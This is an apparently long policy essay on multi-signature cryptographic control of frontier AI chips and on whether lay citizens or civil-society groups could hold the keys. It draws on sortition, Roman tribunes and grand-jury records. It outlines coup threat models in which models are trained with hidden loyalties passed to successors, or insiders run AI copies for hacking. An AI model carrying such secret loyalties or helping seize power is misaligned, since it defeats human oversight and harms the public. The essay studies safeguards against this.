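# Citizens and Civil-Society Groups as Keyholders for Frontier AI Compute

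## What would it mean for a citizen or campaign group to hold a key to AI compute?

In AI policy, compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. Frontier models, the most capable of the day, need thousands of these chips working together, and only a few companies and governments control clusters that large. Several researchers have proposed that nobody should be able to use such a cluster alone. Under their schemes, the chips would start a controlled job only after a set number of keyholders, who could be people or organisations, had approved it with cryptographic signatures.

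Most of these schemes give the keys to governments. Some keys could instead go to lay keyholders, who are ordinary citizens chosen by lottery, or to civil-society groups such as human-rights organisations and consumer associations. No cluster uses such a scheme today with any kind of keyholder, so anyone judging the idea has to rely on engineering proposals for the lock and the record of juries, citizens' assemblies and mixed boards.

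### Why the chips, and why several keys

Chips attract interest because the other parts of AI are so hard to control. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, whereas a chip is a physical object. A large training run is hard to hide because it uses thousands of chips and a lot of power. A government can deny particular users access to chips and can measure how much computing is done. A few firms also dominate key steps in making chips, so a rule about chip design has to apply to only a few companies. Sastry and colleagues concede that this control weakens as better algorithms need fewer operations each year to reach the same performance, and that some small specialised models may be dangerous too.

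A regulator with a single key could block reckless training runs. The argument for several keys rests on the fear that whoever has sole control will misuse it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Once AI systems can do their work, a leader can replace them. A head of state could insist that military robots obey him personally. The chief executive of an AI company could order its AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to later ones until an army deployed them. Or a few insiders could keep the strongest systems for themselves and use millions of copies for weapons design, hacking and political strategy.

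This forecast assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in the fields that matter for taking power, and the robots and hidden loyalties become a threat only once armies and governments rely on AI. If the forecast is roughly right, a lock with several keys would help most against insiders, who could no longer run a large cluster without outside consent. It would help less against hidden loyalties, because the signers would see an ordinary-looking request unless someone had audited the model, and it would help little against robots that already carry the chips they need. Forethought therefore recommends a longer list of protections, including audits for secret loyalties, shared access to frontier systems for several independent parties, and a rule that no single person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

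### From request to running chip

The fullest design for the lock is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, the subject of three linked reports from April 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can monitor the data going in and out. If someone breaks into the enclosure, it wipes the secret keys inside and can permanently disable the AI chip.

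The developer first submits a written request to train a model on specified chips, between specified dates, using up to a stated number of operations. Software converts the request into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. Keyholders sign the hash, so the developer cannot get approval for a small run and then substitute a large one.

Chips can supply some of the evidence keyholders need, such as a signed record of how much computing went into an earlier model or the result of a safety test, without exposing the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes signed records that include a nonce, a single-use number that prevents anyone from passing off an old record as new. But as Petrie and colleagues observe, a chip that searches software for security holes cannot detect whether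 its user means to repair them or exploit them. Keyholders who worry about a coup would therefore depend on auditors, insiders and their own questions for much of what they most need to know. Some of the answers will be trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues want to tightly limit the information that keyholders receive, and suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it.

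Each keyholder who agrees then signs with a private key, and the guarantee processor checks the signatures against a stored list of matching public keys. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives code for this check on a change to the chip's rules, and the same logic would work for a training permit. The program computes the hash and goes through the signatures one at a time. It skips any signer who is not on the list or has already been counted, verifies the rest, and accepts once the count reaches the required number.

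The permit has an end date, which the guarantee processor checks against its own clock. Keyholders have lasting control only because permits expire. A cluster's owner decides which messages reach it and could block an order to stop, so Petrie and colleagues regard refusing to renew a permit as the only reliable off-switch. Shorter permits give keyholders more control but create more work for everyone. Petrie and Aarne note that if chips need a new licence every three months, an operator can ignore a new rule for up to three months. Permits can be delivered through any channel, so even a cluster with no internet connection can receive them.

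### Four signatures out of five

Engineers describe the required number of signatures as a k-of-n rule, meaning that at least k of the n keyholders must sign to authorise a run. With five keys and a threshold of four, a run can go ahead if one keyholder refuses, but not if two do.

If r of the n keyholders refuse, n − r can still sign. The action fails when n − r is smaller than the threshold k, so blocking it takes at least n − k + 1 refusals. With five keys and a threshold of four, that is two refusals. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the number of votes a state needs to block new rules as n − k, which is one too few. In this example, a single refusal would still leave the four signers needed to approve the action.

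The slip matters when designing a lay key, because one citizen key among five, with a threshold of four, gives its holder no veto. Two lay keyholders can block approval if they both refuse to sign, since the other three can't reach four without one of them. The approval logic can hold more complex rules than a plain count, so the designers could also require "any four, including at least one lay signature". If there is only one lay key, that rule gives its holder a full veto.

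If four of the five keys are needed to authorise a run, an attacker must control four to force a dangerous one through, but only two to paralyse the cluster. A keyholder who is ill or has lost the key counts as a refusal, so the scheme also needs a way to replace keys. Requiring all five keys protects best against a forced authorisation but makes sabotage easiest, because one refusal is then enough to block a run. Sastry and colleagues see the same tension in political terms, since such a rule stops anyone acting alone but can also give enormous power to every party with a veto.

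### What a key could open

So far the key has been a permit for a training run, which is the version Sastry and colleagues put forward as a speculative measure for extreme cases. They compare it to permissive action links, the devices that keep a nuclear weapon locked until more than one authorised person has acted. A training key can prevent a more capable model from being trained, but it has no effect on models that already exist.

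A deployment key would control the use of a finished model. FlexHEG chips could encrypt a model so that it runs only on approved devices with particular safeguards switched on, and keyholders could sign to approve that combination of model, devices and safeguards. This key is more relevant to the coup threat, because insiders with exclusive access do harm by running models they already have. Keyholders could not sign for each of the millions of tasks a model performs, so a signature would have to cover a model, a set of machines and a period of time. Petrie and colleagues warn against irrevocable approvals, because people may discover a model's dangers long after its release.

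A key to the rules is the most powerful kind. Its holders use it to approve updates to the guarantee processor's software, and an update can change who may sign in future and how many signatures each kind of decision needs. If a citizen panel held a training key but had no say over updates, those who controlled the updates could remove it. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a setting within a fixed range. Changing the list of signers would presumably require the supermajority.

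Keyholders shut a cluster down by refusing to renew its licence, so a higher renewal threshold makes a shutdown easier. If renewal needs four of five signatures, any two keyholders can shut the cluster down by refusing to sign. For a shutdown to need four people, designers must set the renewal threshold at two, because 5 − 2 + 1 = 4. A lay keyholder's power over a running cluster therefore depends heavily on the renewal threshold.

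### Deadlock and the fallback

In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, every approver must sign a change to the rules, and each set of rules lapses after a period such as three months. Any approver could then refuse to sign as the deadline approaches and demand concessions from everyone else. Aarne and Petrie spend much of their appendix on this problem. Their solution is to let a smaller group of approvers, perhaps a majority, extend the existing rules while talks continue.

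Easy extensions could let a few approvers evade stricter rules. Suppose all the approvers agree to tighten the rules after a new warning about risk. A few of them could secretly sign an extension of the old rules and carry on as before in some of their data centres, where the chips could not detect that a newer agreement existed. Aarne and Petrie do not claim to have settled the matter, but their remedies include a higher threshold for extensions, remote checks on which version a chip is running, and signing devices that number every signature so that two conflicting approvals cannot both go through.

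They also propose a baseline ruleset, a restrictive mode that chips enter when their rules lapse, and liken it to a bill of rights. It would still allow small-scale computing and specific jobs that the authorities had already declared safe. For a lay keyholder, its main value would be in making it easier to refuse. Without a fallback, a refusal might shut down every service that runs on the cluster, and few citizens would want to be responsible for that. The baseline would let much of that work continue while frontier research stopped. The drawback is that operators cannot easily be made to patch a ruleset that is supposed to be irrevocable, so a security hole in it could stay open.

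Adding approvers does not always make decisions more cautious. When every approver must consent to a new rule, the approver least worried about risk decides whether a restriction passes. A lay veto over rule changes could therefore block a safety measure as easily as it could block a looser rule, whereas a lay veto over a training permit can only stop or delay training.

### How much of this exists

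Very little of this exists in working form. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale as of April 2026 and put multiparty control of training runs on the lowest step, "speculative". Ansari found no prototype of it and listed as open questions how to manage the keys, what to do when a signatory fails to respond, and how to choose the signatories. Hardware off-switches, chip-enforced licences and flexHEG are one step higher but still need research and development.

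Some components are already on the market. Nvidia's H100 chip checks that its firmware carries a valid signature and can produce evidence of its own configuration. Developing these into a lock that resists a government with physical access would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimated that chips with built-in guarantee hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other chips at the frontier, from the day a manufacturer starts work. Retrofitted parts or new firmware might take two to four years if they fit existing machines easily. A data-centre operator could build a rule requiring several signatures into its own software much sooner, but could also remove it, so the rule would not protect against the operator.

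### Who would sign

For use within one country, Sastry and colleagues say that government regulators, independent auditors or an international body could hold votes and vetoes. Aarne and Petrie expect the approvers to be major states or groups of states, and think some large multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote. Neither list includes citizens or campaign groups. Aarne and Petrie base their reasoning on bargaining power, since a state that makes chips can stay out of an agreement unless it gets a key. A citizen picked by lottery has nothing comparable to withhold, and so would hold a key only if stronger parties agreed to it.

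Two details in their appendix still come close to the case of lay keyholders. They suggest that a bloc of smaller states could act as one collective approver. A group of citizens could hold a single key in the same way. They also consider splitting a state's votes among several independent representatives, but expect that states would press the representatives to vote together.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, comes closer to requiring an outsider. His January 2025 essay *d/acc* describes industrial AI chips that would need signatures every week from three major international bodies to keep running. At least one of the bodies would have no military affiliation, and each would have a veto because all three must sign. The signatures would apply to every device at once, so the signers could not spare a favoured company or an army. Buterin wants the ability to cut the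 world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment, as a stopgap if legal liability proves too weak. He repeated the idea in December 2025 in response to Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on data centres, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*. The non-military body need not be a lay one, since a body of civilian officials would qualify. The scheme is also poorly suited to stopping a coup inside one company, because the signers would have to shut down everyone else's chips too.

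Sortition, the choice of people for a public role by lottery, could supply signers from outside government. Ancient Athens filled its council and most of its offices by lot, and many countries still pick jurors this way. The organisers of a modern citizens' assembly draw members from a list, called the sampling frame, and usually adjust the selection so that the group resembles the population. The members hear evidence, deliberate and in most cases make recommendations. A key would also give them the power to block. One person could hold the key, or a citizen panel could hold a single key jointly and vote on whether to sign. If a panel of 25 needs 13 votes to sign, its vote is a k-of-n rule inside the k-of-n rule for the keys. Sortition suits a lock against coups because a plotter cannot tell years ahead whom to cultivate, and nobody can campaign for the post.

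Civil society means organisations that belong to neither the state nor business, such as charities, trade unions, churches, professional associations, and human-rights and environmental campaigns. A civil-society seat is a place on a governing body, or in this case a key, reserved for one of them. An organisation can keep a key for decades, hire a cryptographer and guard the device that stores the key, all of which would be hard for a citizen with a job and a family. But it also has to keep its donors and pursue the cause its members expect it to. A group that opposes all large training runs would presumably never sign for one, and under a five-of-five rule, where every keyholder must sign, its refusal would block them all.

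## Who has proposed giving ordinary people power over frontier AI, and what would it add?

Many writers want ordinary citizens to have a say over frontier AI, and several published detailed plans in 2026. None appears to have proposed giving a citizen a cryptographic key. Citizens would advise under some plans, choose the rules AI companies follow under others, and witness a slowdown between rivals under one. A few plans come close to giving citizens a veto, though more over companies than over chips.

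### Advice from a billion users

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who designs citizens' assemblies, has written much of this literature. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), Landemore, Sorota and Tang called for in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, ending in a global citizens' assembly. Landemore thought by August 2026 that there might not be time for that, and proposed a quicker start in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026). The companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI would ask their users what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution for AI. People would then debate the draft online. If time allowed, national and local assemblies would follow, and a global assembly could ratify, amend or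 replace the text.

Landemore admits that chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity and that the labs would control the models summarising their views. She cites an *Economist* investigation that found some of the 25 models it compared were more secular or more individualist than any society. No court could enforce the finished constitution. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate, though not without consequences. Here the consequences might include exclusion from preferential deals on compute and chips, and states and companies would presumably decide whom to exclude.

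Other proposals also stop at advice. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) set out several formats for worldwide deliberation, including local dialogues under a common framework and an expert body that commissions them. The results would go to companies and policymakers as reports and suggestions. Such advice may well improve ordinary AI policy, but it would do little against insiders who mean to seize power, because they can ignore it.

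### Choosing the rules

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes giving citizens a decision that would cost companies money. A council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would study AI for three months and then serve for two years. It would pick three "constitutions", documents setting out the values a developer trains into its models. The candidates would come from AI labs, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. A model would have to follow one of the three chosen constitutions to qualify for federal contracts.

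A company could still refuse and give up the contracts. It could also sell the government an approved model while training others to different standards, which Frazier expects and accepts. This leaves a large loophole for a chief executive planning a coup. The council would also depend on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that would vet the council's training material and screen the candidate constitutions. A government that wanted a particular result could start by pressuring the center.

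*How to Make AI Serve the Public*, from the non-profit One Project, proposes a Global AI Assembly whose decisions would bind companies everywhere. Citizens drawn by lot would set goals and red lines, and an expert body would turn them into standards. Governments would do most of the enforcing, through controls on compute, regulation, taxes and other means. Citizens would therefore decide what the compute controls are for, but they would not sign any approvals. One Project says explicitly that the assembly would not approve individual classified operations, just as the US Congress does not approve individual military missions. Someone else would decide whether a particular training run crossed a red line, and that is the decision an insider would want to corrupt.

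Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, makes a reasonable case for keeping citizens out of individual decisions. Xiyue argues that assemblies are good at setting limits in advance and at judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately, but are poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed, specialist knowledge and information that may be dangerous to share. Emergencies also leave them little time to deliberate.

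A training permit does not fit neatly into this division. It concerns one run, but a developer can apply weeks ahead, and a licence that lapses every three months comes up for renewal on a known date. Slowness is therefore a weaker objection to a lay key than it would be to a lay emergency committee, though the worries about knowledge and secrecy remain.

### A witness that rivals could believe

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that frontier AI development should slow down. Landemore and Tang (2026) explain in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* why agreement among chief executives would not end the race. Washington and Beijing each fear that the other will pull ahead, and American labs use that fear to argue against binding rules at home.

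Landemore and Tang describe both races as stag hunts, after a parable of Rousseau's. Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, and a hunter leaves only for fear that somebody else will. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to a lab, racing is worth 3 whatever its rival does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. The lab then does better by slowing only if its rival is more than 75% likely to slow too.

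On this account, the labs and governments need assurance more than they need coercion. They need a way to check what the others are doing and a witness they all find credible. Evaluators who are hired by the labs and apply the labs' own risk thresholds would not reassure a rival government. For this role, Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both labs and states, though selecting its members fairly from the whole world would be difficult.

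A witness can raise the lab's estimate above three in four but can't stop a run, as a lock could. If a rival's chips won't start without an outsider's signature, the lab no longer has to guess at its rival's intentions. But both governments would have to accept the lock first, which already requires much of the trust the lock is supposed to supply.

### The nearest things to a veto

In *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, Antoine Vergne imagines several juries, each drawn by lot, working in parallel on safety review, economic transition, rights and the global commons. Another jury would settle conflicts between them, and a public ledger would record every hearing, vote and expert briefing. The safety-review jury seems a natural choice to hold a key. But Vergne does not specify whether it could stop a training run or only comment on one, and it would be hard to keep a public ledger of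 hearings that involve trade secrets or classified evidence.

A seat on a company's board would give citizens more definite powers than an advisory role. In *Why Davos attendees should be backing a Global Citizens' Assembly*, published by Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and Rich Wilson repeat a proposal Landemore made with the philosopher John Tasioulas that a citizens' assembly drawn from all over the world should replace or join OpenAI's appointed board members. Boards can usually dismiss a chief executive, which none of the advisory plans would let citizens do. But citizens who only joined the existing members could lose every vote, and the plan covers one company. One Project also suggests that the public could hold "golden shares" in large AI companies. Such shares often carry a veto over particular decisions, but a company that breaks the rules can carry on until a court intervenes,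 which it could not do if its chips needed a signature to run.

Of the engineering proposals for joint control of training runs that Ansari compares, only one specifies its signers, and it names governments. Anyone who wants to give ordinary people a key therefore has to build the case for it from arguments that others made for different purposes.

### Legitimacy and capture

Most of these writers begin with legitimacy. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a handful of executives and officials make dangerous choices in private without answering to voters. Austin cites polling in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre building while safeguards are put in place. One Project cites a Blue Rose Research poll in which 66 per cent supported citizen panels that help set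 AI rules. None of these figures measures support for the much bigger step of giving a veto to a randomly chosen member of the public.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* argues instead that representative government should decide how society manages frontier risks. Voters can remove a government, but not a citizen chosen by lottery. That would be a strong argument for relying on government if reckless companies were the only danger, but requiring several keyholders is also meant to stop a head of government from using AI to take power, and that person may well have been elected.

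Lay keyholders also cannot claim to speak for the public in the way that elected officials can. Samuel Bagg, a political scientist, points out in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* (2022) that a representative sample usually needs thousands of people. If half the public would refuse a particular permit, a random panel of 25 could easily have 30 to 70 per cent of its members against it, and a single citizen cannot be statistically representative at all.

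Bagg thinks lotteries are better used to stop powerful people from capturing public decisions. He describes how wealthy interests get sympathetic people elected or appointed, appeal to the ambitions of those already in office, and benefit from the biases that officials share as members of a political elite. All three could affect the keyholders of an AI cluster. A company with a say in choosing its auditor will pick a friendly one. A regulator may hope to work for the company in a few years. A security official and a lab director may both assume that losing to China is the worst thing that could happen, so neither questions it. A nurse chosen by lottery to hold a key for a few months owes the job to nobody and has no career in AI to protect.

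Bagg reads the historical record as supporting this use. Athens, the late medieval Italian republics and the English courts introduced lotteries largely to keep factions and powerful men from installing their own people. These lotteries could frustrate a faction even though most of them drew from small pools that looked nothing like the wider population.

Some supporters of sortition would go much further. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero's 2014 proposal would replace elected legislators with randomly chosen citizens, who could sit in separate legislatures for single issues. Bagg objects that somebody would have to divide up the issues and decide which mattered most. He also argues that lawmaking is so open-ended that newcomers would need years of training, and whoever trained them would become a prime target for capture. He prefers "citizen oversight juries", which would judge a narrow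 question against a clear standard, much as a trial jury does. A jury that found a captured decision could have it overturned or sent for further review. In a summary of the article, Bagg gives even more weight to deterrence, because people are less likely to try to corrupt a decision they expect citizens to review.

Signing a permit can resemble the work of a juror or of a legislator, depending on what the keyholder has to decide. Checking that an independent auditor has examined the model for hidden loyalties, and that the request names everyone who will control it, is like a juror's work. Deciding whether the model would be good for humanity is closer to legislation, and a citizen would need a long briefing from people who have their own views. Bagg's argument supports giving citizens a key for questions of the first kind, but it gives little support to a general power to judge the direction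 of AI. Separate evidence is needed on whether citizens can handle even the narrower questions.

### Why should anyone defer to a random few?

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, thinks that government by lottery would be undemocratic even if it produced good decisions. In the panel discussion that Hennig, Lafont and colleagues (2023) published as *Debating Sortition*, she argues that a tiny group would think and decide for everyone else, who could not hold it to account or shape its agenda and could only defer to it blindly. She also doubts that the results would be better, because policies on vaccines or the climate work only if millions of people cooperate, and those who took no part in the deliberation would not have been persuaded by it.

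The second argument is much weaker against a lock. If the keyholders refuse a permit, the chips do not start, whether or not the public agrees. Engineers and investors would still have to tolerate the system, and a string of refusals that most people found silly would probably end it.

Her first argument is harder to answer. Bagg replied on the same panel that neither elections nor lotteries can be trusted to express a true popular will, and that both are valuable so far as they make it harder for powerful groups to get their way. On that view, a lay keyholder does not need to speak for the people. A veto also requires less deference than a law, because its holder can block an action but cannot order one, much as a Roman tribune could block a magistrate. But this only partly answers her, because if a refusal delays a model that would have helped to find a medicine, the patients who needed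 it must live with the decision of people they never chose.

Lafont supports citizens' assemblies that help the wider public form its own opinions, but she objects to letting them decide in its place. She thinks rule by experts or elites fails for the same reasons, so she would also object to the public's existing deference to a few executives.

I think that last point suggests the best available compromise. If a lay panel had to publish its reasons for refusing, and an elected legislature could overrule it after an open debate, a refusal would start the kind of public argument that Lafont wants. Her objection would then apply mainly to lay vetoes that are final. But a would-be autocrat with an obedient legislature could have it overrule the panel.

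The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* makes a related complaint that research on AI and democracy in general concentrates too much on sortition and deliberation, and should study the lasting publics that shape how people act together. Anyone persuaded by this might prefer to give a key to a trade union or a large rights group, whose members can at least argue with their leaders and replace them.

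### What a third key does to the risk

Whether giving a layperson a key makes a cluster safer depends heavily on the signing rule. Suppose two insiders, perhaps a company's security chief and a government official, must both approve each run, and an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of capturing each of them in a given year. If these chances are independent, the attacker has a 9 per cent chance (0.3 × 0.3) of capturing both.

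A third keyholder could be a citizen whom the attacker has a 50 per cent chance of capturing. This figure is higher to reflect Bagg's warning on the panel that randomly chosen people might be easier to influence than politicians because they have no ties to larger social groups. If all three must sign, the attacker must also capture the citizen, which halves the risk to 4.5 per cent.

If any two of the three keyholders are enough, the attacker can still win by capturing both insiders, which happens 9 per cent of the time. The attacker can now also win by capturing the citizen and exactly one insider, which adds 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 21 per cent. The total is 30 per cent, more than three times the risk without the citizen.

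A more honest citizen does not fix the two-of-three rule. Even with only a 5 per cent chance of capturing the citizen, the attacker succeeds about 11 per cent of the time, which is still worse than 9 per cent. But a compulsory lay signature reduces the risk even if the citizen is fairly easy to corrupt.

The assumption that the insiders are independent is implausible, since both may answer to the same president or fear the same prosecutor. If p is the chance of capturing each insider and ρ is the correlation between their captures, the chance of capturing both is p² + ρp(1 − p). In the table, the citizen remains independent of both insiders.

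| Correlation between insiders | Two insiders must sign | All three must sign | Any two of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 4.5% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 9.75% | 30% |
| 1 | 30% | 15% | 30% |

A compulsory lay signature removes 4.5 percentage points of risk when the insiders are independent and 15 points when they always fall together. The more the insiders resemble each other, the more an outsider is worth. (The last column stays at 30 per cent only because the citizen's chance of capture is exactly one half. As the correlation rises, the attacker gets both insiders more often and exactly one of them less often, and the two effects cancel.)

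These numbers overstate the protection the lay key adds because they use the average chance of capturing a citizen. An attacker who has already captured a security chief and a government official is probably rich, powerful or both, so the calculation should use the chance that such an attacker could also capture the citizen. If that chance is 90 per cent, requiring the third key reduces the attacker's chance of success only from 9 per cent to 8.1 per cent.

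A panel might be harder to capture than one person. Suppose 25 citizens hold the key jointly and 13 must vote to sign. If an attacker has an independent 30 per cent chance of capturing each member, the chance of capturing at least 13 is below 2 per cent. But at 50 per cent each, the panel is no safer than a single citizen, and one dishonest adviser who briefs all 25 could mislead them together. These calculations also leave out deterrence. A lay key would offer more protection if it discouraged some attackers from trying.

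Protection against capture has to be weighed against wrongful refusals, which hurt ordinary users of the cluster. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which discussed sharing control of AI systems among several parties, warned that a system is not worth sharing if the parties shut it down so often that it becomes useless. Suppose that each insider wrongly refuses 5 per cent of harmless requests and the citizen wrongly refuses 10 per cent, all independently. Requiring both insiders to approve would then block 9.75 per cent of harmless runs. Requiring the citizen's signature as well, which protects best against capture, raises that to about 18.8 per cent, while letting any two of the three approve a run reduces it to 1.2 per cent.

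With 12 harmless requests a year, the compulsory lay key would cause about one extra wrongful refusal annually and cut the yearly risk that an attacker forces a run through by 4.5 percentage points. On these invented figures, the key is worthwhile if a forced run does more than about 24 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. That condition seems easy to meet if the forced run could help someone seize a country and the refusal delays a company by a month. But if the attacker can capture the citizen nine times in ten, the forced run would have to be about 120 times as harmful. The condition is also harder to meet if a refusal would shut down services that people depend on, unless the chips have a restricted mode that keeps those services running.

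## How have lay bodies with a veto used it?

The refusal rates in that calculation were guesses, but historians and courts have recorded how some lay bodies used a veto. Rome's tribunes have the longest record, although they were elected politicians. American grand juries are more like a citizen panel because courts pick their members at random. Grand juries have also faced an unusual number of politically charged cases since 2025.

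### The tribunes of Rome

In 494 BC Rome's plebeians, the citizens outside the patrician families that held all political power, walked out of the city in a dispute over debt. To end the walkout, the Senate let them have their own officials, the tribunes of the plebs, who numbered ten for most of the Republic. The tribunes could propose laws and summon the Senate, but their most important power was the veto. Matsusaka (2026) counts their veto over other officials among the devices that kept power in Rome divided.

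A tribune had to use this power in person. *How to Roman Republic 101, Part IIIc* (2023) describes a station near the forum from which tribunes could watch the magistrates and step in when one tried to arrest somebody. (By the late Republic, magistrates were staging arrests of their opponents, knowing that a friendly tribune would free them.) A tribune who intervened had religious protection, since anyone who harmed a tribune became accursed, along with his family and property. A chip lock instead puts the burden on the developer, who has to come to the keyholder and can't run anything in the meantime.

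Each tribune could also veto the other nine. In 133 BC the tribune Tiberius Gracchus proposed taking public land from rich occupiers who held more than the legal limit and giving it to the poor. His colleague Marcus Octavius vetoed the bill and refused to withdraw the veto. At Gracchus's request, the popular assembly removed Octavius from office, and the bill became law. Later that year, a group of senators and their followers beat Gracchus to death, even though a tribune's person was supposed to be sacred.

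Octavius could block the bill only while he remained a tribune. A lay keyholder's veto would have the same weakness if the other keyholders could replace that keyholder during a dispute.

Because any one of the ten tribunes could stop the rest, the rich needed only one ally among them to block a reform. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule notes in *Power to the People* that the patricians and the senatorial class co-opted tribunes at various points. If every keyholder had a veto, a single ally among them could block stricter rules for the chips, though not get a coup plotter a training permit.

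Some Romans tried to write laws that bypassed the veto. In *On the Agrarian Law*, Cicero attacks a land bill of 63 BC that would have given an official his powers even if a tribune vetoed the separate law that normally conferred them. The bill's author was himself a tribune. A programmer could hide a similar override in a chip's software, so a lay keyholder would need somebody trustworthy to read the code.

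### A tribunate chosen by lot

In *Machiavellian Democracy* (2011), the political scientist John McCormick proposes reviving the office in the United States as a People's Tribunate. Each year a lottery would pick 51 private citizens for a single one-year term, excluding the wealthiest 10 per cent of households and anyone who had made a career of public office. The tribunes would meet every working day and receive a salary.

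The tribunes could veto, by majority vote, one act of Congress, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision a year. Congress would have to wait a year before bringing back a vetoed bill. The tribunes could also call one national referendum, whose result would have the force of a federal statute, and start impeachment proceedings against one official from each branch of government. The next year's tribunes could indict their predecessors for misconduct by a two-thirds vote.

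Vermeule likes the ambition of McCormick's proposal but objects to its quota. If the tribunes can strike down only one statute a year, elites can pass two bad ones and be sure of keeping one. A yearly limit on refusals would fail in the same way for compute, because a developer who knew the panel could refuse only three requests would file four bad ones. Vermeule also expects elites to capture the experts who brief the tribunes. McCormick proposes using non-partisan experts, but that doesn't help much if elites in both parties share the same bias.

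A review on the blog Equality by Lot, also titled *Machiavellian Democracy* (2011), objects that 51 people are too few to represent the country, and that lobbyists could easily find them and hide payments offshore. It adds that the tribunes, as amateurs, would not know which experts to call. The reviewer doubts that a constitution already prone to gridlock needs another veto, and thinks a randomly chosen body should only vote on others' proposals, not call referendums. That last objection does not apply to a keyholder, who only answers requests.

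Critics have argued most about barring the rich. In *An Egalitarian Case for Class-Specific Political Institutions*, Harting (2023) responds to the charge that this violates equal political rights by arguing that formal equality cannot be an absolute constraint in societies where the wealthy already dominate politics. Harting concedes that the rich could still bribe the members. In *The Tribunate as a Realist Democratic Innovation*, Prinz and Westphal (2024) think wealth is too crude a test of who belongs to the elite and would draw members from the whole population. Wealth also seems the wrong test for a compute key, because a modestly paid employee of an AI company has more at stake in a permit than a rich person with no ties to the industry.

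Austrup (2024) argues more broadly in *Democratic Innovation Beyond Contestation* that ordinary people who can only contest decisions still have too small a share in writing the laws. For a lay keyholder, the equivalent of a share in lawmaking would be a vote on the signing rules.

### Grand juries in ordinary years

Nobody has tried McCormick's tribunate, but randomly chosen Americans already have a veto over federal prosecutors. The government cannot try anyone for a federal felony unless a grand jury indicts them or the accused waives indictment. Between 16 and 23 citizens sit on the jury, and 12 must vote in favour. Blocking an indictment takes 12 refusals when 23 jurors are present but only five when 16 are, so every absence makes blocking easier. Absences would have the same effect on a citizen panel that needed a fixed number of votes to sign.

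Grand jurors decide whether there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the accused committed the crime. They hear only the government's side, and prosecutors can present hearsay that a trial court would exclude.

Grand juries hardly ever refuse to indict. In fiscal 2016, the most recent year with published figures, they turned down six cases. The Pulse of NH's *DOJ has faced uphill battle securing indictments against some administration opponents* compares that with 69,451 felony defendants, or about one refusal in 11,600. Just Security's *Zero Evidence* gets an even lower rate by dividing the six by more than 150,000 criminal matters, a total that includes suspects whom prosecutors never took to a grand jury. The highest count in the last decade of published data was 23 refusals in 68,413 cases in 2007, or about one in 3,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Track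 Failed Indictments as DOJ Falls Under Scrutiny* (2026). A citizen panel that refused at the 2007 rate and saw 12 requests a year would turn one down roughly every 250 years.

Federal prosecutors declined 22 to 26 per cent of the cases referred to them between 2020 and 2023, which kept many weak cases from reaching a grand jury (Ballard Spahr, 2026). A low refusal rate alone therefore does not show whether a panel approves whatever it is shown or whether people avoid bringing it requests they expect it to refuse.

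### The refusals of 2025 and 2026

Federal grand juries began refusing to indict more often in 2025. By August 2026 Just Security had counted at least 18 publicly reported refusals under the second Trump administration, many of them in cases against protesters or the president's opponents. Three grand juries in Washington refused to indict Sidney Reid, whom prosecutors accused of assaulting federal officers while she filmed an immigration arrest. After a judge threw out a mortgage fraud indictment against New York's attorney general, Letitia James, two grand juries in Virginia refused in December 2025 to indict her again.

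In February 2026, prosecutors asked a grand jury to indict six Democratic members of Congress who had told soldiers in a video that they could refuse illegal orders. None of the jurors voted to indict, according to Political Wire's *No Grand Jurors Voted to Indict 6 Democratic Lawmakers* (2026).

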